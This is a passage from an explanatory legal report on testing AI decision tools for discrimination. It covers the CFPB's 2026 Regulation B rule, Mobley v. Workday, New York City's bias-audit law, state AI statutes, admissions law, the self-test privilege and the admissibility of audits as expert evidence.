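The law is less certain in lending because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact. Support for such claims came from the act's history and from Regulation B, which had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. The CFPB's 2026 rule expressly eliminates that test, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, but still prohibits disparate treatment, as KPMG notes in *CFPB Final Rules*.

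Courts may disagree with the CFPB, because since a Supreme Court decision in 2024 they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes their likely response as unclear. The rule also leaves other laws in place, so mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), and under some state laws. The rule will probably most affect credit cards, personal loans and other lending not tied to housing.

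These changes affect which audit results matter to a federal regulator. In its spring 2026 report to Congress, the CFPB said it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Evidence that a model's decision changes when only the borrower's race is edited would interest the bureau more than evidence that a neutral criterion excludes more borrowers of one race. The lender could still dispute that the model's response to race was intentional.

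### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human resources software, in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. According to his complaint, he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

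The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. In July 2024, it dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In allowing the disparate impact claims, the court cited the number and timing of the rejections and the allegation that biased data had shaped Workday's tools.

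Workday argued that it only supplied software and that laws about employers did not cover it. But those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interviews. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes a human agent from an automated one. The ruling established only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make Workday liable.

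In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Such a collective action includes only people who opt in, unlike most class actions for damages. The collective covers applications since 24 September 2020. According to the blog Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday had told the court that its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin held that whether the tools put older applicants at a disadvantage was a question common to all of them, and that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from them.

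On 6 March 2026, Lin held that the ADEA lets job applicants, not just employees, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had reached the opposite conclusion, as HR Dive (2026) reported. In early July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The ruling of 22 June is the most relevant to proxies. It let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. It also let one applicant pursue a disability claim based on medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In March, Lin had dismissed an earlier version of this claim because it gave no facts about how the software discriminated against people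 with physical disabilities. A confirmed edit that removed a period of medical leave would be such a fact.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs have also asked to represent nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed those classes and moved to break up the existing collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If the court breaks up the collective, the people who joined it would have to sue individually. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

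### The evidence that Mobley needs

The dispute is now largely about records of what happened to real applicants. To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

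Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because applicants get rejections and silence from almost every employer. Comparing rejection rates by age, for similar jobs with and without the features, would be much more informative.

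That comparison requires data that the plaintiffs have struggled to get. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman and colleagues describe an order of 29 May 2026 in which a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Some of these employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, but the employers own it and Workday has no legal right to demand it.

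The judge did order Workday to produce reports it had filed with the government about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools for its hiring. One of these reports, the EEO-1, counts employees by job category, race and sex but not by age, so it will not help much with the age claim.

A self-audit of Workday's tools could not fill these gaps. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and gives a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court's orders don't describe it as a language model, and an auditor may have no way to get an edit from it. Matched applications could show whether a rating falls when a graduation date suggests an older applicant, and a fall would be evidence of causation. But this would test today's software, which may differ from the version that rated someone in 2021, and the plaintiffs would still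 need selection rates.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, comes closest to requiring the selection rates that a disparate impact case needs. An employer may not use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace its judgment in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit's results and notify candidates who live in the city.

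The audit calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It then divides each rate by the highest rate. In the payroll example, it would report 1.00 for men and 0.67 for women. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.67 and continue to use the tool.

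A self-audit would not satisfy the law because it doesn't produce these rates. The law also requires an independent auditor, which excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or supplier, or has a financial interest in either. The required audit leaves out age and disability, so it would not have tested most of Mobley's allegations. It also doesn't identify the criterion that causes a low ratio.

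Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts separately, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Employers can also avoid the law by deciding that their tool does not "substantially assist" a decision. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

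### State rules that bear on testing

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required impact assessments, but on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the new law eliminates that duty. The new law focuses on transparency, notice, records and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It is due to apply to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says this depends on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then. A Colorado employer could use a self-audit to prepare for questions about a rejection, but the new law does not appear to require one.

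Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for one. The Act does not require an audit, but if editing only an applicant's ZIP code reliably changes the decision, the employer has an obvious reason to investigate.

California gives employers the clearest incentive to test. Its regulations on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. That evidence includes how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. An employer that finds a penalty for parental leave and does nothing could therefore be in a worse position than if it had not tested.

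According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, so they can't escape liability by saying that the software made the decision.

### University admissions

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin at universities that receive federal money. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful because they gave weight to applicants' race.

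The group that sued Harvard offered evidence similar to a decision-flipping edit. Its expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, used a statistical model of past decisions to estimate how an applicant's chances would change with race. He estimated that a male Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 35% chance if White, 75% if Hispanic and 95% if Black. Harvard's expert disputed the model, and the trial judge ruled for Harvard. The Supreme Court did not need to resolve that dispute, because Harvard acknowledged that it considered race. If a university used a language model and denied that race mattered, an auditor could test the claim by running the language model again with the applicant's race changed, instead of relying on a statistical model of past decisions.

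Essays make the test harder to interpret. The Supreme Court said that universities may consider how race has affected an applicant's life if they reward a quality such as courage, not race itself. Suppose a model gives a high score to an essay about facing racist abuse. An auditor could change the applicant's race but keep the events and the applicant's response to them the same. If the score falls, the model may be rewarding race, but the score may also have fallen because the altered story is less believable or means something different.

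Title VI does not cover sex. Title IX does, but it exempts undergraduate admissions at private universities, so an edit that exposed a preference for men in those admissions would not by itself show a violation. Rejected students can also make little use of disparate impact, because the Supreme Court held in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. The Justice Department repealed its Title VI rules on disparate impact in December 2025.

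### The lender's self-test privilege

Unlike employers and universities, lenders have a legal privilege for self-audits. Under section 1002.15 of Regulation B, regulators and applicants cannot obtain the results of a qualifying self-test or use them to prove a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The privilege covers the data that the test created and any analysis of it, but not the original loan files, the test's method and dates, or the fact that the lender ran it.

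A self-test must be voluntary, and the lender must design and use it specifically to check compliance with the act. It must also create information that is not in the lender's files and cannot be derived from them. The standard example is a lender that sends in people posing as borrowers to see how its staff treat them. A statistical analysis of past loan decisions does not qualify, because the information already exists.

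A self-audit with invented applicants fits this definition well, because the applications, the model's proposed edits and its decisions are all new. The case is weaker when the auditor edits real applications. The lender could say that its files contain no decision on the edited version, but a regulator could reply that anyone with the files and the model could reproduce that decision. Regulation B does not mention language models, so a careful lender would use invented applicants.

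Purpose also matters, because a lender that generates edits to write denial notices or improve its model has not designed them specifically to check compliance. Under the 2026 changes to Regulation B, the CFPB maintains that the act no longer covers disparate impact. If that is right, a test that looks only for disparate impact may not test compliance with the act.

The lender keeps the privilege only if it takes corrective action when a self-test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, even if no court has ruled on the matter. It must identify the likely cause and extent of the problem and fix it. It must also provide a remedy, such as an offer of credit, to any real applicant whose rights the test shows it probably violated. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or uses them in its defence.

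### The risk of disclosure

Employers have no equivalent privilege and have to rely on the confidentiality of legal advice. Workday did so successfully in the May 2026 order, in which the magistrate judge refused to make it produce the data, code and results of its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose of the tests was to provide legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege. Judge Lin let the decision stand in June.

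In *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, treats the ruling as a model to follow. It advises clients to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for compliance, and warns that ordering a test through a lawyer is not enough to protect the results from disclosure. An employer that runs a routine self-audit and involves lawyers only after a complaint will probably have to hand over the results, including the model's proposed edits that failed in fresh runs. An applicant's lawyer could cite an edit such as "change the applicant's age to 30" as evidence of age bias, whether or not it changed the model's decision.

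Conversations with a chatbot may be especially hard to keep out of a lawsuit. Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts the Workday ruling with earlier decisions on AI-related data, including United States v. Heppner. In that case, a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that documents a defendant had created with an AI chatbot on his own initiative were not privileged. If a manager asks a screening model why it rejected someone, the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain the exchange.

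An employer that wants to use its testing as a defence, as California's rules allow, will probably have to disclose the underlying data as well. The audits best protected from disclosure are also less credible, because lawyers choose the data and nobody outside can check it. An independent audit with published results is much better evidence, but the employer can't keep bad results private.

### Getting an audit admitted as expert evidence

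In federal court, a party would normally introduce an audit through an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that party must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider factors such as the method's known error rate, whether others can test it, whether experts have reviewed it and whether the field generally accepts it.

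Expert testimony based only on a model's proposed edits would probably fail. Most of the edits that models offered as the smallest change failed in the 2025 tests, and the expert would have no error rate for the main question of whether the edits name a protected characteristic when it affected the decision.

Fresh runs are much easier to defend. The expert can describe every input, report how often the decision changed, calculate how likely that result would be by chance, and let the other side repeat the test. Matched applications also have a long history as evidence of discrimination in housing and employment.

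The opposing lawyer would focus on whether the test matched the real decision. The expert therefore needs the prompt, cut-off and model version that the employer used. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, nobody can rerun the decision, and tests on its successor may show little about why the original model rejected the applicant. An employer that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, but it may not be able to preserve the supplier's model.
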